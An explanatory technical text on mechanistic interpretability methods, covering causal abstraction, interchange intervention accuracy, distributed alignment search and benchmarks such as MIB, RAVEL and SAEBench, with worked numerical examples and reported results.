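A log odds ratio of 9.95 shows that a patch pushed the output a long way towards a chosen word, but it doesn't test any account of how the model computes its answer. To test one, researchers write it as an algorithm with named intermediate values and work out what the algorithm would output if one of those values changed. Then they make the matching change in the part of the network that is thought to hold the value, and check whether the network's output is the same as the algorithm's. This comparison is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on its variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network.

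### A network that adds three numbers

Stanford AI Lab introduces the idea with a small network that takes three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and always outputs their correct sum. Its one hidden layer has three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. A researcher suspects that L3 stores $S$.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the algorithm computes $S = 3$ on the base and $S = 9$ on the source. If the researcher overwrites the base value of $S$ with 9, the algorithm outputs $9 + 3 = 12$. This is the counterfactual label, and it differs from the ordinary answers to both inputs, 6 and 15. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by copying L3's activation from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, that is some evidence that L3 stores $x + y$.

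An output of 12 is weaker evidence that the network first stores $x + y$ than it looks. A network that first stored $y + z$ would also output 12 after a swap of that sum ($1 + 11$), and so would one that stored $x + z$ ($10 + 2$), because each number in the source (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base (1, 2, 3). Stanford AI Lab uses the pair (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), for which $x + y$, $y + z$ and $x + z$ predict 14, 12 and 13 respectively. Designing the test therefore includes choosing pairs for which rival algorithms predict different outputs.

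If L3 passes on all inputs, the researcher can use the same test to check whether L1 stores $z$. If swapping L2 never changes the output, L2 plays no part in the sum. The whole algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network once every variable has a counterpart that behaves as predicted.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom pass on every pair, so researchers report the share they pass. This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

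$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs on which the patched network gives the counterfactual label}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

Suppose the researcher tests L3 on 200 pairs. On 160 of them the swap should change the output, and the network gives the counterfactual label on 120. On the other 40, $x + y$ is the same in both inputs, so the swap should leave the output unchanged, and it does on 38. The IIA is $158/200 = 79\%$.

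A patch with no effect would pass on those 40 pairs, which call for no change, and score 20%. With 100 pairs of each kind, the same ineffective patch would score 50%, and the score of the patch on L3 would rise to 85% even if its success rate on each kind stayed the same. An IIA therefore means little without knowing how many pairs call for a change. Like top-token accuracy, it also counts each pair only as right or wrong.

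Ordinary accuracy can't replace IIA because it covers only runs without interventions. The adding network gets 100% whether it sums $x$ and $y$ first, sums $y$ and $z$ first, or adds all three in one step. Stanford AI Lab cites 2022 work by Geiger and colleagues showing that models can have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect IIA. Such models solve the task with a different algorithm from the hypothesised one, and they may fail differently on unfamiliar inputs.

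### How DAS finds what to swap

In the adding network, one neuron might hold the sum. In a language model, a variable may be spread over thousands of numbers that also carry other things, and there are far too many combinations to test one by one. Early work narrowed the candidates with probes and similar tools. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the combination instead. It goes as follows:

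1. The researcher chooses a site and a number of dimensions, $k$, for the variable to occupy.
2. The network processes the base and the source, giving vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at that site. DAS multiplies both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates (and may reflect) a vector without stretching it.
3. It overwrites the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
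4. It rotates the result back by multiplying by $R^\top$, and the rest of the network runs from there.
5. The loss is $-\log p(\text{counterfactual label})$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to lower it over many pairs, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher freezes $R$ and computes the IIA on pairs held out from training.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h' = R^\top\big(m \odot R h_s + (1 - m) \odot R h_b\big)$$

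where $m$ has a 1 in each of the first $k$ places and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

An invented two-neuron version of the adding network shows why the rotation matters. Suppose $x + y$ lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and $z$ along (−0.8, 0.6). The two neurons hold (−0.6, 4.2) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (0.6, 10.8) on the source input (4, 5, 6). The output layer computes −0.2 times the first neuron plus 1.4 times the second, which gives the correct sums, 6 and 15. Swapping in the source's value of $x + y$ should give 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping only the first neuron gives 5.76, and swapping only the second gives 15.24, so neither neuron stores $x + y$. The right $R$ rotates the base and source vectors to (3, 3) and (9, 6). Swapping the first coordinate gives (9, 3), which rotates back to (3, 9), and the output is $-0.6 + 12.6 = 12$.

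Testing on held-out pairs guards against memorising particular examples, but not against the problem found with the CausalGym controls, where DAS learned to produce outputs the network has no mechanism for.

### MIB: one benchmark, two kinds of claim

Until recently, most groups that reported an IIA chose their own task, model and pairs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test with fixed pairs, public leaderboards and a private test set. Its four shared tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, plus a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

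The first of its two tracks, circuit localisation, compares methods for finding the connections that matter for a task. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Mueller and colleagues compute each circuit's faithfulness as a normalised recovery, with the fully ablated model as the zero point. They then plot faithfulness $f$ against the share of connections $k$ and summarise the curve with two numbers:

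$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. If circuits of nearly every size had a faithfulness of 0.8, CPR would be about 0.8 and CMD about 0.2. If their faithfulness were 1.2 instead, CPR would improve to about 1.2, but CMD would still be about 0.2. Reporting both metrics separates task performance from similarity to the model, which a single faithfulness score mixes together, but it doesn't explain why a circuit's faithfulness exceeds 1.

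A circuit whose performance stays at 0 until it includes more than half the model, and then rises steadily to 1, has a CMD of $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. Random circuits in the four language models scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Circuit sizes above 20% of the model account for four fifths of the area, so finding a very small circuit that works improves a method's CMD only slightly.

The best method overall was a form of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of carrying out every patch. This form averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs, and its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22. Carrying out every patch was not always better. On IOI, this exact method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, where the gradient method scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples for the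 exact method, and measuring connections one at a time may poorly predict the effect of changing many together.

### Localising a variable

The second track, causal variable localisation, scores most tasks by IIA. Each submission names a variable in a given algorithm, a site in the model, a way of turning the vector at that site into features, and which of those features to swap. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the correct answer in the list, then looks up the letter at that position.

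Suppose the base question labels its choices A, B, C and D, and the answer is D. The source question labels its choices M, Q, T and X, and the answer is Q. Swapping the position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question. Swapping the answer letter should make it answer Q. A patch that carries both the position and the letter can't pass both tests.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with whole-state patching and with three methods that learn which features to swap from a fixed set. The three sets were the vector's own dimensions (which they call neurons), its principal components (PCA), and the features of a published SAE. The table gives the average IIA over layers for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

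| Method | MCQA, answer letter | MCQA, position | ARC (Easy), position | Addition, carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| PCA | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Whole-state patching | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

The perfect scores in the first column show little, since copying the whole vector at a late layer also transfers the answer. Position separates the methods better, and DAS scores highest there. This is partly to be expected, because DAS is the only one of the five methods that builds its features from the algorithm's predictions. DAS also didn't lead in every case. On the carried 1 in Gemma, it averaged 31% and the neurons averaged 33%.

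Across all 16 combinations of model and variable for which Mueller and colleagues report both, SAE features had a lower average IIA than neurons. At the best layer, SAE features were ahead in three cases, each time by one point. Training a dictionary, which takes a lot of compute, therefore gave no advantage in isolating these variables. The researchers had named the variables in advance, so the comparison doesn't show that SAEs are useless for discovering variables nobody thought of. They also didn't search exhaustively for each method's best settings.

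### The missing carry

The addition task illustrates what IIA can reveal about a model that answers correctly. The hypothesised algorithm adds the units, stores whether to carry a 1, and uses that to compute the tens. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the output from 42 to 32, because the source has no carry.

Llama answers 96% of the additions correctly, and the benchmark keeps only pairs on which the model gets both answers right, so its ordinary accuracy on the tested pairs is 100%. Yet the best alignment for the carry reached only 65%. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma, which reads numbers one digit at a time, as no better than chance.

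Even the 65% needs to be compared with a baseline. A patch that did nothing would score about 25%, because half the pairs are random and the carry doesn't change in half of those, while all the other pairs require a change. A patch that copies the source's finished answer can score higher without isolating any carry. For example, one of the specially built pairs has 17 + 75 as its base and 11 + 71 as its source. Swapping the carry should turn 92 into 82, but 82 is also the source's answer, so copying that answer passes the test.

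Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. They leave the second possibility to be tested by submissions with more complex features.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

A shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the variable track.

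The circuit entries improved scores mainly by combining several attribution methods or by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. On IOI in GPT-2 small, averaging four methods raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best gradient method from the original benchmark. Both scores are large overshoots. The entry that discarded unstable connections matched or beat the same gradient method's CMD on several tasks, but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.14.

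Both entries in the variable track extended DAS with nonlinear functions. The nonlinear version passes the features through a small MLP during training, while a simpler version, which the team called orthogonal, uses a single squashing function. The table shows average IIA on Llama-3.1 8B in per cent, with a dash where there was no entry. The first three rows cover facts about cities from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that MIB includes in this track.

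| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| MCQA, answer letter | 94 | – | 95 |
| MCQA, position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Addition, carried 1 | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains on city facts are large, but the more flexible nonlinear version did no better there than the simpler orthogonal one. The orthogonal version didn't solve the carry, where it performed about as well as DAS, and the team didn't enter the nonlinear version for that task.

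Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive method may find variables that the model doesn't contain, and they ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries. This worry is harder to apply to the MLP, which is used only in training. If the final swap is still linear, part of the gain may come from easier optimisation rather than from finding nonlinear structure. Telling the two explanations apart would require a direct comparison.

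### Why a flexible map can fit almost any algorithm

The warning rests on a proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which examines what happens if DAS replaces its rotation with any reversible function, called an alignment map. The map turns the hidden vector into a list of new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them, and the inverse map turns the list back into a hidden vector. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

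Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough width and depth to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

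Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that makes it fit the network perfectly. The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Suppose the adding network takes whole numbers as inputs and actually stores $x + y$, but the researcher wants to show that it stores $y + z$. The map gives every hidden state a code, and each coordinate of the code is enough to identify the input. For example, the state for (1, 3, 5) could become (17, 17), and the state for (4, 5, 6) could become (42, 42).

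Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No ordinary input has that code, so the proof can choose which hidden state it maps back to. We can recover both inputs from the code and calculate the false algorithm's prediction, $1 + 11 = 12$. The proof therefore maps (42, 17) to an unused hidden state from which the network outputs 12. It does the same for every other mixture, and there are always enough unused states because there are only countably many codes but uncountably many hidden states.

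After such a swap, the network always gives the predicted output, so the IIA is 100%. However, the map did the addition, and the network only turned a chosen hidden state into an answer. A rotation can't do this in general, because it applies the same linear rule to every vector and so can't send each mixture to a separately chosen hidden state.

Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. It shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. Some of the assumptions can also fail, since networks with certain activation functions can give two inputs the same hidden state, and some language models may be unable to produce every token.

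### Hierarchical equality and untrained models

Whether such maps are learnable is an empirical question, and Sutter and colleagues tested it first on a task called hierarchical equality. The input consists of four short vectors. The network must say whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two do:

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big)$$

If the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, the answer is false. Replacing the left pair's "match" with a "no match" taken from another input should change the answer to true, because then neither pair matches.

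They trained a three-layer MLP that solved the task with over 99% accuracy, then tried three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, the usual linear map, and a nonlinear map that is a reversible neural network. With the linear map, IIA for the two equality variables was high in early layers and much lower in the third. From the linear map alone, a researcher would have concluded that the variables are easy to find early on and hard to find later. With the nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers.

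The most flexible map reached over 80% even in an untrained, randomly initialised network. However, one false-looking algorithm, in which the network copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the hidden states do contain the first vector, and they attribute the failure to the map being too small.

The next experiments tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the order is ABBA and the answer is Mary. Replacing the variable's value with ABAB should change the answer to John.

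With the nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet the map could still fit the algorithm to them, although less well after training than before. In the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every step tested. The linear map approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

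These results go beyond the theorem, since an untrained model doesn't meet its assumption that the network does the task. The learned maps also worked on held-out examples, so an ordinary train–test split didn't expose the problem.

### Three ways to make a high score mean more

Most of the replies come from Sutter and colleagues. The simplest is to allow only linear maps, as standard DAS does. Their Pythia experiment supports this, since the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But they say they can't justify that intuition formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests it may have learned some of the task too. Other researchers have also found features that networks appear to encode nonlinearly. If a linear map fails to find the carry variable, the model may have no carry or may encode it nonlinearly.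 A powerful nonlinear map can't settle which, because it might find a carry whether or not the model has one.

It helps to test generalisation more strictly. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA dropped to a low level. The map had apparently learned something about the particular names instead of their order. MIB's private test set for IOI provides a similar check because it uses names and objects absent from the public data. The shared task had no variable-track entry for IOI, so its nonlinear gains haven't been tested this way.

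Researchers can also run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If a map scores 100% on both networks, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The control labels in CausalGym serve a similar purpose. Subtracting the untrained score isn't a reliable correction. In the two smallest Pythia models, the nonlinear map scored higher before training than after, so the difference would be negative. A positive difference shows that training made the algorithm easier to fit, but a rival algorithm might show an equal difference.

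All three checks depend on how powerful the map is, so readers need to know the map's complexity to interpret a single IIA value. Plotting IIA against complexity would show more, but there is no agreed point at which a map becomes too complex. Research on probes faced the same problem years earlier and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never resolved it.

### Deciding in advance what counts as the intervention

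A related difficulty arises even without neural networks. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) distinguishes an action, which someone performs in the world, from an intervention, which is an operation inside a mathematical model. A causal model predicts the effects of its interventions, so to test those predictions, a researcher must first decide which actions count as which interventions.

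They illustrate this with a dialogue between Omar, who has measured two quantities A and B, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. If she is right, forcing B to equal 5 should not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and should try again. Eventually he finds an action that sets B to 5 without affecting A, and she declares her theory confirmed. But she would have rejected any other result, and the same rule would have "confirmed" the opposite theory, that B causes A.

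Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, no experiment can refute a model that fits the undisturbed data. They also show that, for any action that changes the data, four requirements that sound reasonable together lead to Sofia's rule: an action that behaves like an intervention counts as that intervention; no action counts as two interventions with different effects; the classification doesn't depend on which other interventions are under study; and no intervention creates new dependencies between variables. One solution is to count an action as an intervention only if it sets a variable independently of its causes. Some results can then refute the model, but this stricter definition also rejects others that a softer kind of intervention would explain.

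Like Sofia's procedure, DAS searches for a change that has the predicted result. Here, the intervention in the algorithm is "set $x + y$ to 9", and training searches for a change to the network that has the result the algorithm predicts. Testing the frozen map on new pairs can then show that the hypothesis is wrong. The test is less likely to do so if the researcher tries every layer, several subspace sizes and several kinds of map, then reports whichever combination scored highest on the test pairs.

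## Checking that the target property changed and the others did not

In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", a model should prefer "locks" to "lock", because the verb agrees with "boy". Suppose a researcher edits a representation to make the subject plural, and the model switches to "lock". The edit would score well on both normalised recovery and IIA, because the logit difference moved and the output matches the prediction. But the edit may also have changed "keys" from plural to singular. The verb doesn't depend on "keys", so the model would still choose "lock", and no score based on the verb would show the change. The researcher might then report having found where the model stores the subject's number, when the edit changed the number of other nouns too.

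*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes two separate scores for an edit. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the property it targeted, and selectivity is how little it changed other properties.

### Validation probes

Canby and colleagues studied edits made with a probe, a method they call causal probing. Checking such an edit with the same probe would be circular, because the researcher chose the edit to change that probe's reading. They therefore trained separate validation probes on different sentences, one to detect whether the subject was singular or plural and one to do the same for the second noun.

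In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, which come from Wikipedia, the second noun is singular after about 86% of singular subjects but only about 71% of plural ones. A probe trained on such text could partly predict one noun's grammatical number from the other's, and would then falsely indicate side effects. They therefore trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the editing probes' training data because researchers who use these methods often can't remove it.

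A validation probe gives each possible value of a property a probability. After an edit that should make the subject plural, the goal distribution $P^*$ gives "plural" a probability of 1. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between that goal and the probe's reading $\hat{P}$:

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad \delta(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the probe assigns probability 0.9 to "plural" and 0.1 to "singular" after the edit, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9.

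Selectivity compares the readings for another property before and after the edit:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

The divisor $m$ is the largest distance that the original reading allows. Suppose the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The distance is 0.4 and the largest possible distance is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.5. If the researcher checks several other properties, selectivity is the average over them. Both measures take the distance for each sentence before averaging, so damage in opposite directions can't cancel out, unlike in Barez and colleagues' specificity formula.

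Reliability combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

With $C = 0.9$ and $S = 0.5$, reliability is 0.64, while the ordinary average is 0.70. The gap is much wider for extreme cases. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, and if the probe already gave "plural" a probability of 0.01, the edit's completeness is 0.01. The ordinary average is then 0.505, but the harmonic mean is 0.02. The harmonic mean is just as low for an edit that changes the target completely but destroys the other properties, because it can never exceed twice the smaller of the two numbers.

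### Six kinds of edit to BERT

Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, a 12-layer Google model from 2018 that predicts missing words. They edited its vector at the position of the missing verb with six methods:

- INLP removes a property. It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction that the probe reads, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats.
- RLACE also removes a property. It pits a linear classifier against a projection in order to find a small subspace whose deletion defeats the classifier.
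- AlterRep replaces a property's value. It uses INLP's probes, but pushes the vector to the plural side of each one instead of deleting the directions.
- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack also replace the value. They come from research on fooling image classifiers, and they follow the gradient of an MLP probe until it reads "plural", while limiting how far any one number in the vector can move.

Each method has an adjustable strength. The table gives each method's final-layer results at the strength that maximised its reliability.

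| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

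No method did well on both completeness and selectivity. Stronger settings generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, so a researcher who reports only one of these measures can improve it by changing the strength.

The selectivity column is less certain than it looks. The validation probe for the subject was 99.4% accurate, but the one for the second noun was 88.4% accurate, which is close to the roughly 82% that always guessing "singular" would score on the test set. Selectivity was also measured on only this property, and about 83% of sentences have no second noun before the verb.

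### Whether the scores predict behaviour

To see how the edits affected behaviour, Canby and colleagues also fed the edited final-layer vectors to BERT's output stage and measured how far its accuracy fell from the original 98.6%. More reliable edits generally caused larger falls. With AlterRep, accuracy dropped almost to zero at most strengths. BERT nearly always chose the wrong verb form, as it should after an edit that flips the subject's number.

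Part of this pattern is expected, because a perfect replacement makes the model wrong every time, whereas a perfect removal should only reduce it to chance accuracy. Removal therefore can't lower accuracy as much, however well it works. The gradient methods are more informative because they could lower accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had dropped much further. A researcher who tuned these methods for the largest effect on the verb would have chosen an edit that did more harm to the second noun.

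The ranking also changed with depth. The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The best scores overall came from PGD and FGSM in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number nonlinearly at first and more linearly near the output, where a final linear step has to separate the answers. They say this neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis that networks represent most features as directions. But the change in ranking does mean that a linear edit's success in the last layer is a poor guide to how well it will work in the middle layers.

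The early-layer results may have another explanation. Gradient methods are designed to change the output of an MLP probe, and the validation probes were also MLPs, so an edit could change the output of both without changing anything the model uses. Linear validation probes gave the same ranking in each layer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The behavioural check covered only the final layer, so it doesn't help here.

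These results cover one old model, one grammatical task and two properties with two values each. Canby and colleagues chose this setting for its simplicity, and the formulas do not depend on it. The ranking of methods might well differ in a large modern model.

### Removing a property and replacing it

Removal needs a different goal from replacement. If the subject's number is really gone, the validation probe should have no preference, so $P^*$ gives each of the $k$ possible values the same probability. The distance from that goal can't reach 1, so the formula rescales it:

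$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

If the property has two values and the probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 0.7, that probability is 0.2 from the goal of 0.5, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, so the difference in their completeness (0.33 and 1.00) can't come from which directions they target. One explanation is that the validation probe is inaccurate on the vectors INLP produces. AlterRep replaces "singular" with "plural", which gives a vector that should resemble the one for "The boys with the keys". INLP removes number, and the result corresponds to no English sentence because every subject noun is either singular or plural. The probe was not trained on such vectors, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

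Canby and colleagues accept that this probably explains the low scores, but they attribute the problem to the idea of erasing a property rather than to their measure or any particular method. Their reply is persuasive as practical advice, because BERT's own output stage has never received a vector without information about number either, so its response is as hard to interpret as the probe's. The reply is weaker as a defence of the completeness score. If the probe misreads vectors after a removal, we can't infer from the score of 0.33 how much information about number INLP left behind.

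About 70% of the subjects are singular, and a probe that fell back on that rate would have produced a completeness of 0.60. A score of 0.33 means that the probe still gave its most likely answer an average probability of about 0.83, so it was using something in the vector. Some of that may be real information about number, because INLP and RLACE delete only what a linear probe can find, and an MLP can also detect nonlinear traces. Both methods scored higher on completeness when Canby and colleagues switched to linear validation probes, as one would expect if the methods had left such traces.

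The goal of equal probabilities is also specific to causal probing. Researchers also erase properties such as gender from representations so that nobody can train a classifier to recover them. The right test for that is to train a new probe on the edited vectors. After a perfect erasure, the probe can do no better than predict the overall mix of labels. In causal probing, the model is fixed and can't relearn, so Canby and colleagues don't retrain the validation probe either.

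### RAVEL: changing Paris's country but not its language

Side effects can also be detected from the model's answers, without a validation probe. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that edits one fact about an entity and then tests the model on the others. If a feature encodes a city's continent, copying its value from a run about Tokyo into a run on "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia", but the same edit on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

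RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. The source run can be another question or an ordinary Wikipedia sentence, such as one that calls Tokyo a large city. For a base entity $E$, a source entity $E'$ and a target attribute $A$ (one of $n$), the scores are

$$\text{Cause} = \Pr[\text{answer} = A_{E'}] \qquad \text{Iso} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr[\text{answer} = A^*_E]$$

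$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute that get the source's answer after the intervention. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about a non-target attribute that keep their original answer, averaged over all non-target attributes.

Suppose an edit changes the country correctly in 80% of questions. The model keeps the original language in 40% of questions, the continent in 60%, the time zone in 70%, and the latitude and longitude in 90% each. Iso is the average of those five figures, 0.70, and Disentangle is the average of Iso and the 80% success rate, 0.75. The edit changed the language in 60% of questions, but this is hard to see from Iso because the high scores for latitude and longitude raise the average.

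Disentangle also gives about 0.5 to an edit that does nothing, since Cause would be near 0 and Iso near 1, whereas a harmonic mean would be near 0. The exact score depends on how often the model was right before the edit, which was about 95% here, and on how often two entities share a value. Replacing everything also scores about 0.5, with Cause near 1 and Iso near 0.

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, editing the vector at the entity's last token. They tried every layer and reported results from the best one. The table gives each method's Disentangle score as a percentage, for entities and for question templates not seen in training.

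| Method | What it changes | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | The entire vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Selected principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Selected features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | A subspace that linear probes rely on | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Selected dimensions of the vector | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multitask DBM | The same, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
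| DAS | A learned subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multitask DAS | The same, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Most of these results are poor compared with the baseline of about 50 for leaving the model alone. Whole-state patching and PCA scored below that baseline, and the SAE and the adversarial probe scored about the same as it. Part of the SAE's problem is that it reconstructs the vector imperfectly, which can change answers even before a feature is swapped. DAS and DBM had the advantage of learning from the model's answers after an edit, as DAS did in MIB.

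Ordinary DAS optimises only Cause, and it had large side effects. For example, swapping its continent subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The multitask version adds a penalty for changing other attributes and had much smaller side effects. Using more dimensions usually raised Cause and lowered Iso, much as stronger edits to BERT increased completeness but reduced selectivity.

Even multitask DAS couldn't separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests the cause is in the model, not the training objective. Language and continent were separable. Separation improved with depth. For the country feature, Iso rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, where Disentangle peaked.

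A perfect score may not be desirable. An edit that moves Paris to Japan gets a perfect isolation score only if the model still puts the city in Europe. If the model infers the continent from the country, both will change, and this would count as an isolation failure in RAVEL even though the edit touched only the country. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such ripple effects may be unavoidable and that some attributes may have no separate features to find. A low Iso score therefore has at least two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished from the score alone.

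RAVEL doesn't rely on a probe to interpret an edited vector. It copies feature values from real runs, so the model can reach each value, though the combination of old and new values may not be natural. But RAVEL finds only the side effects it tests for, and because the answers are short facts, it wouldn't detect that the model's longer text had become incoherent.

### SAEBench's tests of sparse autoencoders

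Reconstruction error and sparsity, the usual criteria for SAEs, don't show what happens when someone edits the features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of such edits on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It includes a version of RAVEL and introduces two tests that delete features by setting them to zero. Deleting is a harder test than steering, because turning up one feature may be enough to change a model's behaviour, but removing a concept requires finding every feature that carries it.

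Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned something it shouldn't have. Suppose the training biographies contain only male doctors and female nurses. A probe trained on them to recognise the profession will partly rely on gender, and it will do badly on a balanced set. The test then deletes the features most responsible for gender and measures how much the same probe improves:

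$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after deletion}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

In one example, a biased probe is 65% accurate on balanced data and a probe without the bias is 95% accurate. If deletion raises the biased probe's accuracy to 80%, it recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points between them, so SCR is 0.5. This is normalised recovery applied to a probe's accuracy. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) is one of the recent papers that use it.

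Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't require biased data. It trains a probe for each class, such as each profession, and deletes the features that matter most to one of them. The score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the others', averaged over classes. If deleting the "nurse" features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' by an average of 3, the score for that class is 0.22. An edit that does nothing scores 0, as does one that damages every probe equally. Because the score is a difference, a fall of 30 points with an average fall of 20 in the other probes scores the same as a fall of 10 with no change in the others.

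SCR and TPP apply probes directly to the edited vectors without running the rest of the language model. This makes them fast, but they can't show that the model would behave differently. Both also work by deletion, so their probes are applied to vectors with something missing, as Canby and colleagues' probes were with INLP.

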